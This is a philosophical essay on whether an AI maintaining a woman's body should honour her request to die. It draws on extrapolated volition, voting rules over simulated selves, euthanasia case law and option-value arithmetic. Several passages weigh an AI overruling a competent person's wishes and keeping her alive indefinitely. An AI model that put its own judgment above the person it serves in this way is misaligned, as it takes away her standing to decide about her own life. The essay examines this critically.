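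Accuracy about current preferences still matters, because an extrapolation has to start from the person as she is. Researchers could also test whether a model can predict small improvements to those preferences. For example, they could ask it to predict how particular patients would change their answers after a doctor corrected a misunderstanding, then compare its predictions with the answers the patients gave once corrected. A model that did well would show that it can extrapolate a short distance, in Yudkowsky's sense. That would be useful evidence, but weak support for the model's account of Ada after 5,000 years of reflection.

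### Rules for people in crisis

Developers' published rules for today's AI systems deal with the more urgent problem of protecting users at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models not to encourage or enable self-harm, and to respond to suicidal thoughts with empathy and information about crisis support. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires the model to direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever a business has instructed. These rules are sensible for a system that often knows little about the person it is talking to, especially since a suicidal crisis can pass. But they don't provide a method for working out what someone would want after long reflection. Ada is not in crisis, and even if her AI gave her the number of a crisis line, it would still have to decide whether to keep her alive.

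## Which verdict should an AI follow when they diverge?

Even if the AI simulates Ada accurately, her branches may disagree about whether she should die now. The AI can respond to her request in three ways. It can help her, for example by giving her a lethal drug. It can stand aside, neither supplying the means to die nor stopping her from using her own. Or it can prevent her death by taking those means away. An even split among the branches may be too weak a reason either to help her or to stop her.

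European human rights law treats these responses differently. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) explains that the European Court of Human Rights takes respect for private life to cover a person's decision about how and when to die, provided she can decide freely. Governments have no duty to help her carry it out, but they must prevent her suicide if she has not decided freely and with full understanding. By that standard, the AI could decline to help Ada, but it would need evidence of pressure or misunderstanding before it stopped her. Disagreement among her branches is not clearly evidence of either, since someone can freely choose a career even if careful reflection could just as easily have led her to another.

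### When doing nothing ends a life

Standing aside is hard to define for an AI that already maintains Ada's body. Suppose it repairs her cells every night, and she would die within a week if it stopped. Continuing the repairs could count as standing aside, because the AI would behave tonight as it did last night, but so could stopping them, because the AI would then leave her body alone. Asking what would have happened without the AI doesn't help either, since Ada would probably have died centuries ago.

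One partial answer, from medical ethics, is to ask whether the patient consents. *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, by the legal philosopher Dworkin (1986), gives the example of a patient who will die unless surgeons amputate his legs. He may refuse the operation, and American law generally respects such refusals. If the nightly repairs are treatment, Ada may refuse them too. An AI that carried on after she refused would be treating her by force, so standing aside would mean stopping the repairs when she asks.

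This answer gives Ada's word more authority than the verdicts of her branches. A designer who wanted the AI to follow Ada's extrapolated volition would still have to choose a default for cases in which the branches disagree and the AI's rule for combining them produces no verdict.

### Letting the current Ada decide

The simplest rule is to do what Ada asks. Even someone who thinks that a person's good depends on her idealized desires can defend a version of this rule. Idealization corrects Ada's mistakes, but if it produces a hundred equally informed and coherent versions of her, none has a better claim to speak for her. Choosing the version most like the present Ada would not help, because the present Ada was the one who needed correcting. The actual Ada should therefore decide, since hers is the only one of these points of view that anyone occupies.

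On this defence, Ada looks over the branches, decides which of these people she would most like to be, and trusts that person's judgement, much as someone appoints a trustee to look after her interests. She may be asking to die today but find that the person she chooses wants her to live.

The branches could vote instead, but sixty of them might favour death for sixty incompatible reasons, leaving Ada with a verdict but no reason she could act on. A trustee's advice would at least come from a single outlook that Ada had chosen.

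Letting the unidealized Ada make the final choice may seem strange, since her confusions made idealization necessary. The defender can reply that she is choosing only among versions of herself that are free of those confusions. This reply works if she understands the branches well enough to compare them. But she would have to learn about them in some order, and that order could influence her choice.

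Yudkowsky also leaves the final decision to the actual person in everyday life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a helpful friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky argues that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents dealing with children.

Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to very powerful machines. In his example, a genie tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, but Fred orders it to stop arguing and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. An AI might predict Ada much better than a friend could, which would weaken one reason for deferring to her. Any tendency the AI had to interfere would depend on how its developers built it.

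### Sixty branches against forty

Suppose the AI runs a new set of 100 branches and asks each one how much better its preferred option is. Sixty favour death by 2 units each, and forty favour life by 5. Ada still asks to die. The table applies five rules to this result and to a second one, in which the sixty favour death by 5 units each and the forty favour life by 2.

| Rule | 60 favour death by 2, 40 favour life by 5 | 60 favour death by 5, 40 favour life by 2 |
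|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Death, 60 to 40 | Death, 60 to 40 |
| Add up the strengths | Life, 200 to 120 | Death, 300 to 80 |
| Minimize the largest regret | Life | Death |
| Require two-thirds agreement | No verdict | No verdict |
| Follow the current self's request | Death | Death |

A branch's regret is how much it loses if the AI chooses the option that branch doesn't favour. In the first result, some branches would lose 5 units if the AI chose death, while none would lose more than 2 if it chose life, so an AI following the regret rule chooses life. The number of branches on each side doesn't matter under this rule. If 99 branches favoured death by 2 and one favoured life by 5, the AI would still choose life.

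Only the two rules that use strength change their answers when the strengths swap. The majority rule counts a mild preference the same as a desperate one. A rule that follows Ada's request does not use the branches, so the AI would not need to run them, except perhaps to give her information.

The two-thirds rule prevents the AI from acting on a narrow majority, but the default determines the outcome when neither side reaches two thirds. If the AI keeps Ada alive whenever there is no verdict, death needs 67 votes and life needs only 34. If it stops the repairs instead, those numbers are reversed. A designer can therefore describe the rule as neutral even though one outcome needs almost twice as many votes as the other.

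### What is a unit?

The totals of 120 and 200 can be compared only if a unit is worth the same in every branch. In the standard theory of utility, a person's choices between gambles show how large one difference in value is compared with another for that person, but they don't fix a unit that other people share. If the AI doubled every score one branch gave, the scores would still fit that branch's choices. If a unit for the sixty were worth more than 1⅔ times a unit for the forty, the sixty's total would exceed 200 and the rule that adds up strengths would choose death.

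The AI could give every branch the same range, scoring its worse option 0 and its better option 1. But with only two options, every branch would then prefer its choice by 1, so adding up the strengths of these preferences would be the same as counting votes.

Ada's branches share a starting point, which should make them easier to compare than strangers. The AI might define a unit as the value of one good day with friends, since the present Ada knows what that is worth to her. But some branches may come to care much less about good days. Everything else they want would then look more valuable when measured in good days, even if they wanted it no more than before.

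Sceptics conclude that there is no fact about which branch wants something more. Their opponents can reply that we often make rough comparisons like this, such as when parents judge which of two children minds more about a broken toy. These comparisons may be good enough when one preference is obviously trivial, but they are less reliable for telling a preference of strength 2 from one of strength 5 in minds that nobody has met.

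### A parliament of branches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom imagines someone who gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. She would live selfishly most of the time but might give some of her income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would concede almost everything else to secure that funding.

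The delegates bargain as though an option with 60 per cent of the votes had a 60 per cent chance of winning, although the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. This gives a majority a reason to bargain even when it could win without concessions. For Ada, the delegates would be branches instead of moral theories.

If the only question were whether Ada should die now, the branches would have nothing to trade and the vote would be 60 to 40 for death. But suppose the forty offer to let her give up her duties and live quietly. If each of the sixty thinks this makes living on 3 units better, they will prefer life to death by 1 unit. Each of the forty thinks the change makes living on 1 unit worse, so they still prefer life by 4. All hundred branches can then vote for life. Each branch compares only its own gains and losses, so this solution doesn't need a common unit.

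The sixty would find it harder to make a similar offer, because after Ada dies, little is left to bargain over except what happens to her belongings and her friends. The parliament therefore gives the branches that favour life a bargaining advantage they would not have in a simple vote. The deal also depends on Ada's cooperation. If she refuses to live quietly, the sixty will have given up their votes for something they cannot have.

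How the AI divides the options can also change the result. In Ada's original 100 branches, 48 favoured dying now and 52 did not. Suppose the AI splits living on into two options, a life among friends and a life of solitary study, which get 30 and 22 votes. Dying now then has the most votes, even though most branches prefer either kind of life to death.

A Borda count, which gives each branch's first choice two points and its second choice one, can correct this. If the 48 prefer friends to study and the 52 all rank death last, friends score 130, death 96 and study 74. More complex voting rules can settle many such disputes, but the AI still has to decide which options to include.

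### Averaging over a lifetime

The branches are different people Ada could become. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) deals with the related problem of a person whose values change over her actual life. Pettigrew faced this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child, because he knew he might value parenthood differently once he was a parent. He argues that such a person should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and choose by taking a weighted average of how much each self values each option.

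Suppose living on is better than dying by 4 for the Ada of ten years ago, whose closest friend was still alive, worse by 6 for today's Ada, and better by 3 for the Ada of the next century. With equal weights, the average is (4 − 6 + 3)/3, or about 0.33, so she should live. If today's Ada has 60 per cent of the weight and the other two have 20 per cent each, the average is −2.2, so she should die.

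The weights are hard to set without already taking a side. If the AI leaves out the future Ada because she may never exist, equal weights for the other two give an average of −1, which favors death. Averaging also requires the selves' values to be measured in the same unit. And Pettigrew chose weights to decide how to live his own life, whereas an AI choosing Ada's weights would be deciding for someone else.

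### When both answers are "no"

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal includes more cautious rules. Where people's volitions do not converge, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one.

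An AI should be conservative about "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'". Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The rule can count against keeping Ada alive, even though it appears to protect her life. If some distant branch warns "do not let me die", the AI should take the warning seriously even if it cannot follow the branch's reasons. But another branch may warn "do not keep me here", perhaps because it foresees centuries of a life that Ada will come to hate, and that is also a "no". Rewording "help me die" as "stop keeping me alive" turns a "yes" into a "no" without changing what Ada wants.

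Yudkowsky's preference for ruling out narrow parts of the future offers a way to choose between the warnings. Death tonight is one narrow outcome, while living on includes many different futures, so ruling out death tonight takes less control over what happens to Ada than ruling out everything else. However, this depends on how the AI counts futures. If Ada only wants her life to end, she may see every way of living on as the same refusal.

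Ada has already made a decision, so it is also unclear which decision the AI would be waiting for. If her branches disagree because they differ over what kind of person she wants to be, the AI might wait for her to decide that. But if she has heard the branches' arguments and still asks to die, the AI needs another reason to treat the matter as open, such as option value, the extra worth of keeping later choices available.

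When the disagreement becomes too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This is a sensible precaution for a machine that might remake the world. But if Ada's AI suspended itself or shut down, her nightly repairs would stop and she would die. Someone would first have to arrange for another system to take over, and that system would need instructions about whether to keep her alive.

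Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky says he now regards the rules about coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", optional arrangements for a pleasant future that might not belong in the initial design. He worries that they would make it too hard for people to rewrite the programmers' first attempt, since people would have to compromise even on how to remove the requirement to compromise. "Listen carefully for 'no'" should therefore not be presented as his settled rule. A similar problem could arise for one person if designers permanently built such a rule into Ada's AI, because she could be unable to change it even after long reflection.

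### The patient who said "not now"

A Dutch court case shows two such warnings in conflict. In 2016 a doctor in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. According to Buijsen, the woman had written an advance directive four years earlier, soon after her diagnosis. Her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and she did not want the same for herself. The directive asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home but was still somewhat competent. About a year before she died, she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right".

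By the time she entered the nursing home, she could no longer make the decision. When the doctor asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times with words like "not now". A physician who saw her there thought she seemed happy, though there was also evidence that she was suffering. Her husband asked for euthanasia based on the directive.

The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, then woke and tried to sit up while receiving the first drug. Her family helped hold her down while the doctor gave her the rest.

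Five official bodies judged the case and disagreed. The committee that reviews euthanasia cases thought the two versions of the directive conflicted. It said the doctor should have been cautious because death is irreversible, and should have stopped when the woman had to be held down. Two disciplinary boards also faulted the doctor, though the second reduced her reprimand to a warning.

A criminal court then found that she had acted with due care. The court reasoned that if the directive required the woman to choose the moment herself, it would have no effect once she lost the ability to choose. The Supreme Court upheld this judgment in April 2020 and set aside the warning.

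According to *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, the Dutch Supreme Court's English statement of its ruling, a doctor may follow a directive that specifically asks for euthanasia in advanced dementia. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor should consult two independent physicians. The doctor cannot go ahead if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition does not match the one she described. But Buijsen notes that, once a patient can no longer form a will on the subject, the doctor need not automatically treat an objection as withdrawing the directive, though it is still evidence about her condition.

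Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court failed to justify its reading of the law, because it did not mention fundamental rights in either judgment or discuss how to reconcile a person's right to choose the time of her death with the state's duty to protect vulnerable people. He allows that its interpretation may still be the best one. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported that the guidance for doctors became less strict later that year as a result of the ruling.

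The ruling permits doctors to help but does not require them to. Of the 947 assisted deaths involving dementia that Dutch doctors reported between 2012 and 2019, only 14 relied on a written directive. If the doctor in The Hague had declined, the woman would have gone on living in the kind of place she had asked never to live in.

### Dworkin against Dresser

Dworkin defended the earlier self decades before the case. He argues that we should respect people's choices about their own lives because choosing makes them responsible for shaping their lives according to their own values. On this view, someone who decides in advance how she wants to be treated if she develops dementia is deciding what kind of life she will have had. Dworkin prefers this reason to the idea that people usually know their own interests best. That idea is a weak reason to follow a directive about a condition the person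 had never experienced, and it cannot explain why we let people make choices they know are bad for them.

Dworkin tests the idea with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the man is still competent when he begs, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if he is sure to regret it tomorrow. If an accident has left the man temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. So Dworkin's answer depends on whether the man can still direct his life when he changes his mind, not on whether he will regret the result.

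Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a patient with severe dementia pleads for life-saving treatment that she refused in a document signed years earlier, respect for her autonomy would require her doctors to withhold it. He adds that doctors may have other good reasons to treat her, and that refusing any plea for life may be inhumane.

The standard example in the later debate is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, and a medical student who met her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* considers whether she should then get antibiotics for pneumonia, and explains why Dworkin would withhold them. Margo's experiential interests, in pleasure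 and freedom from pain, favour the antibiotics, but Dworkin gives priority to her critical interests, in living by her own idea of a good life, which favour the directive.

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that people can misjudge life with dementia in advance, just as they misjudge life with other disabilities. Patients may also forget the values behind their directives and come to care about other things. She wants families and doctors to closely examine how each choice would affect the patient now, and to reject any that would distress the patient. Dworkin could agree with all of this about the patient's present welfare and still think that welfare matters less than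 the life the patient had tried to shape.

Other critics question whether the later self has lost as much as Dworkin assumes. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that some people with dementia can still form critical interests and have a capacity for autonomy. If so, Margo's present wishes might deserve respect for the same reason as her earlier ones. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires honouring only desires we can attribute to her now. Respect for autonomy would then not require us to follow a directive once the patient had lost the attitudes behind it.

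The dispute only partly applies to Ada, because she can still decide for herself. Suppose she signs an instruction today to end her life in a year even if she changes her mind, and a year later she calmly asks to live. Dworkin would follow the later request, as he would for the competent Jehovah's Witness, and Dresser would have even less reason to enforce the instruction.

Dworkin also insists that only an actual past decision can have this kind of authority. If fitting the patient's character were enough, relatives or doctors would be making her life for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a similar order of priority in the wider literature, where an actual directive comes before a reconstruction of what the patient would have chosen. A branch of Ada is such a reconstruction, so the AI could use it as evidence of what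 is good for her, but not as a decision she has made.

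## Should the irreversibility of death break the tie?

The Dutch committee that reviewed the death of the woman who had said "not now" thought her doctor should have been more cautious because death is irreversible. An AI could reason about Ada in the same way:

1. If the AI keeps Ada alive, she can still die later.
2. If Ada dies, nobody can bring her back.
3. So the AI can correct the mistake of keeping her alive, but not the mistake of letting her die.
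4. When the case for each of two decisions is about equally strong, it is better to make the one that leaves room for correction.
5. So when Ada's branches disagree, the AI should favour life.

The US Supreme Court relied on the third step in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990). A car crash in 1983 had left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted the hospital to stop tube-feeding her. The Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. It reasoned that a wrong decision to continue treatment keeps things as they are, and a medical advance or the patient's unexpected death may eventually correct it, whereas nobody can correct a wrong decision to withdraw treatment. But Cruzan could not speak for herself. Ada is competent, and the Court assumed that a competent person would have a right to refuse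 even food and water that kept her alive.

### From wilderness to life and death

The formal basis of the argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and two papers by Claude Henry from the same year study irreversible decisions whose future costs and benefits nobody yet knows. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the simplest case, in which a planner decides whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land, she can decide again in the next period, when she will know what each use is worth.

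A planner in a hurry could replace the uncertain future with its average and decide everything now. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, did this. It undervalues preservation, because a planner who waits can pick the better use in each possible future:

*average value of the best choice in each future ≥ value of the choice that is best on average.*

The gap between the two sides is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

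Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed similar ideas about business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), where they also commented briefly on suicide. They thought that suicidal people "project the bleak present into an equally bleak future" and so overlook the value of waiting. They suggested that religious and social taboos might correct this error by making suicide seem worse. In *The Option Value of Life* (2019), the philosopher Burri agrees that people often make this error but rejects the remedy, because taboos treat all cases alike and can prolong suffering. She thinks it is better to relieve suicidal people's distress and help them examine why their situation may not be as dire as it seems.

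Because of the same error, the arithmetic below is suitable only for an invented case like Ada's. The arithmetic needs a sound estimate of how likely life is to get better, and despair distorts that estimate.

### What one period of waiting is worth

Suppose continued life is worth −10 to Ada with probability 0.6 and +10 with probability 0.4, and death is worth 0. If she had to choose once and for all, living on would be worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, so death would seem better. But suppose she can wait for one period and then learn which kind of life she has. If it is bad, she will have lost 1 and can still die. If it is good, she will go on and get the full 10.

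| What Ada does | If life is bad (0.6) | If life is good (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commits to living on | −10 | +10 | −2 |
| Waits, learns which is true, then chooses | −1 | +10 | 3.4 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then dies | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |

Waiting and learning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, the most of the four options. Its value turns negative once the loss from a bad period exceeds about 6.7, because 0.6 × 6.7 is about 4, which cancels the expected gain. The argument for waiting therefore fails if the waiting itself would be terrible.

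Burri adapts a result by the economist Ben Bernanke to show that the value of waiting depends on the possible good news, not on how bad the bad news might be. If the bad life were worth −100 instead of −10, committing to life would be worth −56. Waiting would still be worth 3.4 if the first period were no worse than before, because Ada would not have to live through the rest. If the good life were worth 20 instead of 10, waiting would be worth 7.4. An AI deciding whether to recommend waiting should therefore focus on how good Ada's life might become, how likely that is, and how hard the wait would be.

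With these numbers, waiting is the better choice unless the probability of a bad life is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Burri describes a newly diagnosed patient who has a 90 per cent chance of a painful future and a 10 per cent chance of an enjoyable one. She concludes that this patient should most likely go on living and find out, provided he is not already in unbearable pain.

### When there is nothing to learn

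In the last row of the table, Ada learns nothing during the period. Afterwards she faces the same odds as before and still prefers to die, so the expected value of waiting is just that of the period itself, 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. Death is as irreversible as it was in the row above, but waiting no longer improves her expected outcome. As Fisher says of investments, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting.

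The value of learning is 3.6, the difference between 3.4 and −0.2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value measures the value of learning if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net value of preserving. For Ada, the quasi-option value is 3.6 and the option value is 3.4. Quasi-option value can never be negative, so showing that Ada might learn something is not enough to show that she should wait.

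When path dependence lasts, there may be nothing left to learn. If Ada's branches already know the same facts, another century of simulation would only produce the same split. And if things are good for her because her extrapolated volition favors them, there may be no hidden fact about whether her life is worth −10 or +10.

A defender of waiting can reply that Ada's own future choices would settle the question the simulations leave open, because the real Ada will take only one route, while the simulations follow a hundred. In ten years she may have made a new friend, or come to believe that her life is complete, and the AI can then ask one person with one outlook. The arithmetic is the same whether Ada discovers that her life is worth 10 or makes it so, as long as she can still choose afterwards. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for leaving options open when humanity has not yet made up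 its mind.

But Ada has already chosen to die, and if her choice in ten years can settle the question, it is hard to see why her choice today cannot. The AI would also influence what happens to her while she waits, for instance by introducing her to people, so it might produce the answer it is waiting for. The reply is more convincing if Ada herself wants time to decide.

The AI could also be wrong that there is nothing left to learn. If *r* is the probability that the period settles the matter, waiting is worth 3.6*r* − 0.2, which is positive when *r* exceeds 1/18, or about 6 per cent. To reject waiting, the AI would need to be very sure that ten years of real life would not resolve a disagreement among simulations. This calculation covers a single period, and an AI that repeated it at the end of every period might postpone Ada's death for ever.

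### Sixty branches are not a probability of 0.6

If 60 of 100 branches favour death, the AI's procedure produces that verdict 60% of the time. That frequency can't be used as the probability that Ada's life will be bad for her, which the example requires.

Suppose there is a fact about whether the life is bad, the AI starts with even odds, and each branch independently gets the answer right 60 per cent of the time. Every vote for death then multiplies the odds of a bad life by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every vote for life divides them by 1.5. With 60 votes for death and 40 for life, the odds are 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,325 to 1. The probability of a bad life is about 0.9997, and waiting is worth about −1.

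However, branches from the same simulator are not independent. If they share so many gaps and biases that all hundred together provide only as much evidence as one vote for death, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the probability is 0.6 after all, though only by coincidence. The same count can therefore support waiting or dying, depending on how much the branches have in common.

If the branches disagree about values and no further fact settles the disagreement, 0.6 is the weight the AI has given to one group of possible Adas by counting every branch equally, not a probability. The AI can still multiply by it, but the result will be a compromise between the possible Adas rather than a forecast of how Ada's life will go.

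### Years nobody can give back

Both of Ada's choices are irreversible to some extent, although the first step of the argument makes it sound as though she could live on and still return to where she started. If she lives through ten unwanted years and then dies, nobody can give her a life without those years. Burri calls an investment partially irreversible if someone can withdraw from it but will be worse off than if she had never made it, and living on can fit that description.

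The best reply is that the amount of harm matters. In the example, a mistaken wait harms Ada by 1 and a mistaken death harms her by 10. The calculation already includes the unwanted time, and if that time is bad enough, it favors not waiting. The AI can also shorten the wait, although Ada will probably learn less from it.

This reply assumes that dying later would limit the damage. Burri describes someone who has fallen in love with her best friend's partner, is confident that she will betray her friend if she lives, and thinks that this would ruin her life beyond repair. Dying later would not prevent the betrayal. Burri calls the scenario quite dramatic, and it depends on the person being right that nothing could make amends. Still, if Ada fears becoming someone who wrongs others, rather than a spell of boredom, a loss of 1 may be much too low.

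The second step is also less certain for Ada than for people today, because the AI has a good model of her mind. If the AI could later use that model to create someone with her memories, and that person would be Ada, then her death could be reversed but the ten lost years could not. People disagree about whether such a copy would be the same person, and an AI that cannot settle that question has good reason to treat her death as final.

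### Will the option to die still be there?

An AI could persuade Ada to wait and later take away her option to die. Let *q* be the probability that she has lost the option by the time she learns that her life is bad. If she has lost it, she would suffer the full −10 instead of −1, so waiting is worth 3.4 − 0.6 × 9*q*, or 3.4 − 5.4*q*. This reaches zero when *q* is about 63 per cent. If she is certain to lose the option, waiting is worth −2, the same as committing to life from the start.

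An AI that refuses Ada's request because she can die later must therefore protect her ability to do so. Burri draws a similar conclusion about medicine. Suppose a man is in a coma and will probably wake, if at all, with severe brain damage. His family has a stronger reason to keep treating him now if euthanasia will be available later, in case he wakes to a life not worth living.

Ponthiere's *Life as a Trust Game* shows that a guaranteed option to die later does not always favour living on. It treats a life as a game in which an earlier self decides whether a later self will exist, and the later self decides what to do if things go badly. In one version, the earlier self would regard the later self's suicide as disloyal. The earlier self values dying now at 1, a good future at 2, a bad future that she lives through at 1, and a bad future that ends in suicide at 0.5. The probability of a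 bad future is 0.75. If the later self would end her life in that case, living on is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, which is less than 1. If she cannot end it, living on is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, so removing the later option makes living on the better choice.

Ada is asking for death now, so she is unlikely to regard a later death as disloyal. But Ponthiere also mentions the opposite disagreement, in which the earlier self wants the later self to die if things go badly and the later self would rather go on living.

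### A later Ada who wants to live

Ada might worry that living on will change her so much that she adapts to a life that is bad by her present standards and no longer wants to die. From her present point of view, an option to die that her later self will never use is no better than one the AI has taken away. If she is sure she will change in this way, waiting is again worth −2.

The natural reply is that nobody would be trapped, because the later Ada would be free to die and glad to be alive. It is hard to say whom the AI would have harmed. Dying would not preserve the Ada who wished to die either, although it would give her what she asked for.

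Without limits, this reply would justify refusing anyone whose wishes will change, even if the AI changed those wishes with a drug. The AI could ask Ada in advance which changes she would accept. She may say that she would trust her later judgement if she came to love some new pursuit, but not if she merely stopped minding an empty life. The reply works for the first kind of change. For the second, the AI should use her present standards, and the case for waiting may then fail.

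### The dead have no regrets

Since Ada could regret only the mistake of living on, it can seem odd to worry most about the mistake of dying.

But the calculation doesn't include regret. If Ada dies when her life would have been good, she gets 0 instead of 10, and on Nagel's account she has lost something whether or not she ever knows it. An Epicurean would say she has lost nothing. If the missed 10 is not a loss, waiting has only disadvantages and is worth −0.6. An AI that values waiting at 3.4 has already assumed that Nagel is right, even though some of Ada's branches may disagree with him.

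On Nagel's account, survival is not valuable in itself. Burri asks people to choose between dying painlessly tonight and living for seven more years that would leave the total value of their lives unchanged. Most of those she has asked strongly prefer the seven years. Burri thinks they have no self-interested reason for this preference. She suspects that they are either applying a rule of thumb that serves them well when the future is uncertain or shying away from death.

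The philosopher Frances Kamm defends the preference by suggesting that the nothingness after death may itself be bad for a person. Burri answers that a few more years of life would not shorten an endless nothingness. If the nothingness ended with the universe, our ancestors would be worse off than we are just because they lived earlier, which she finds implausible. If Kamm is right, the AI should favour life slightly even when it knows that both options are otherwise equally good. On Burri's view, irreversibility gives the AI a reason to favour life only when it is uncertain about something.

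### A tiebreaker, a presumption or a veto?

A weak rule in favour of life acts as a tiebreaker, applying only when the other considerations are balanced or settle nothing. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court adopted one in the case of Conroy, an 84-year-old nursing-home resident who could not decide for herself about a feeding tube. The court gave priority to clear evidence of what the patient wanted. Without it, doctors could stop treatment if weaker evidence suggested she would have refused it and the burdens of her life markedly outweighed its satisfactions, or if her suffering made treatment inhumane. Doctors should err in favour of preserving life only if none of these tests was met.

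A presumption is stronger, because it can outweigh a clear majority. For example, an AI might help Ada to die only if at least 90 of her 100 branches favoured it. Missouri applied this kind of rule to Nancy Cruzan, who had told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". The trial court thought this was enough evidence to stop her treatment, but Missouri's highest court called it unreliable, so the treatment continued. A veto is stronger still, and would keep Ada alive even if all 100 branches favoured death.

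The irreversibility argument works best as a tiebreaker. If a good life and a bad life are equally likely, living through a period worth +1 or −1 has an expected value of zero, so any chance of learning from it makes it worthwhile.

The argument can also support a presumption whose strength varies. If a bad period does 1 unit of harm and will reveal the truth, waiting is better until the probability of a bad life reaches about 91 per cent. If it does 5 units of harm, waiting is better only until that probability reaches about 67 per cent. A rule that always required 90 branches would not account for the harm of waiting or what Ada could learn from it.

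Irreversibility alone cannot justify a veto. If every branch favoured death for sound reasons and there was nothing left to learn, waiting would have no option value, even though death would still be irreversible. A designer might still want a veto because she distrusted the simulations or feared that someone would tamper with them, but that is a different argument.

Even if waiting is better for Ada, it does not follow that the AI may force her to wait. Burri thinks option value could help justify stepping in when someone's wish to die rests on ignoring the chance that life will improve. But Ada might have considered that chance carefully and still decided it was not worth another ten years. The AI could tell her it disagreed and show her the calculation, but it would need a further reason to overrule her.

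## Would a rule that favours waiting ever let anyone die?

Suppose that every ten years the AI reviews Ada's request to die, finds her branches split, and decides in favour of life because death is irreversible. Each refusal makes her wait only another decade, and the AI can always tell her that she may still die later. But if her branches stay split forever, she will never be allowed to die, which amounts to compulsory immortality. Of her original 100 branches, 84 would refuse compulsory immortality, so a rule for handling their disagreement would impose something that most of them agree in rejecting.

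How long she waits depends on what the AI treats as a tie. Suppose it runs 100 new branches at every review, and each has a 48 per cent chance of favouring death. If the AI lets her die whenever more than half of them favour it, she will probably die within a few reviews, but only by chance. If it treats anything short of 67 branches favouring death as a tie, the chance that it lets her die is about 1 in 10,000 at each review, and she can expect to wait about 100,000 years.

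Science fiction has many protective machines of this sort. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots built to guard people from harm end up forbidding nearly everything people enjoy. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a computer with almost unlimited power will not let anyone stay dead. These stories illustrate the worry but are not evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

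### When to stop waiting

The mathematics of optimal stopping deals with when to accept what is on offer and when to wait for something better. Someone selling a house, for example, can take today's offer or pay another month's costs in the hope of a higher one. She should sell once the improvement she can expect is less than the cost of waiting.

For Ada, let *r* be the chance that one more period shows her life to be worth 10. Otherwise the period costs her 1, and she faces the same choice again. Death counts as 0, as in the two-period argument for waiting. If she would die after one more disappointing period, the gain from waiting is

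*10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1.*

This is positive when *r* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose *r* falls after each disappointing period.

| Review | Chance of good news (*r*) | Gain from one more period | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 3.4 | Wait |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.2 | Wait |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | Wait |
| Fourth | 0.05 | −0.45 | Release Ada |

So a rule that gives weight to the irreversibility of death can still let her die. These calculations, like the earlier ones, are not suitable for anyone in a suicidal crisis.

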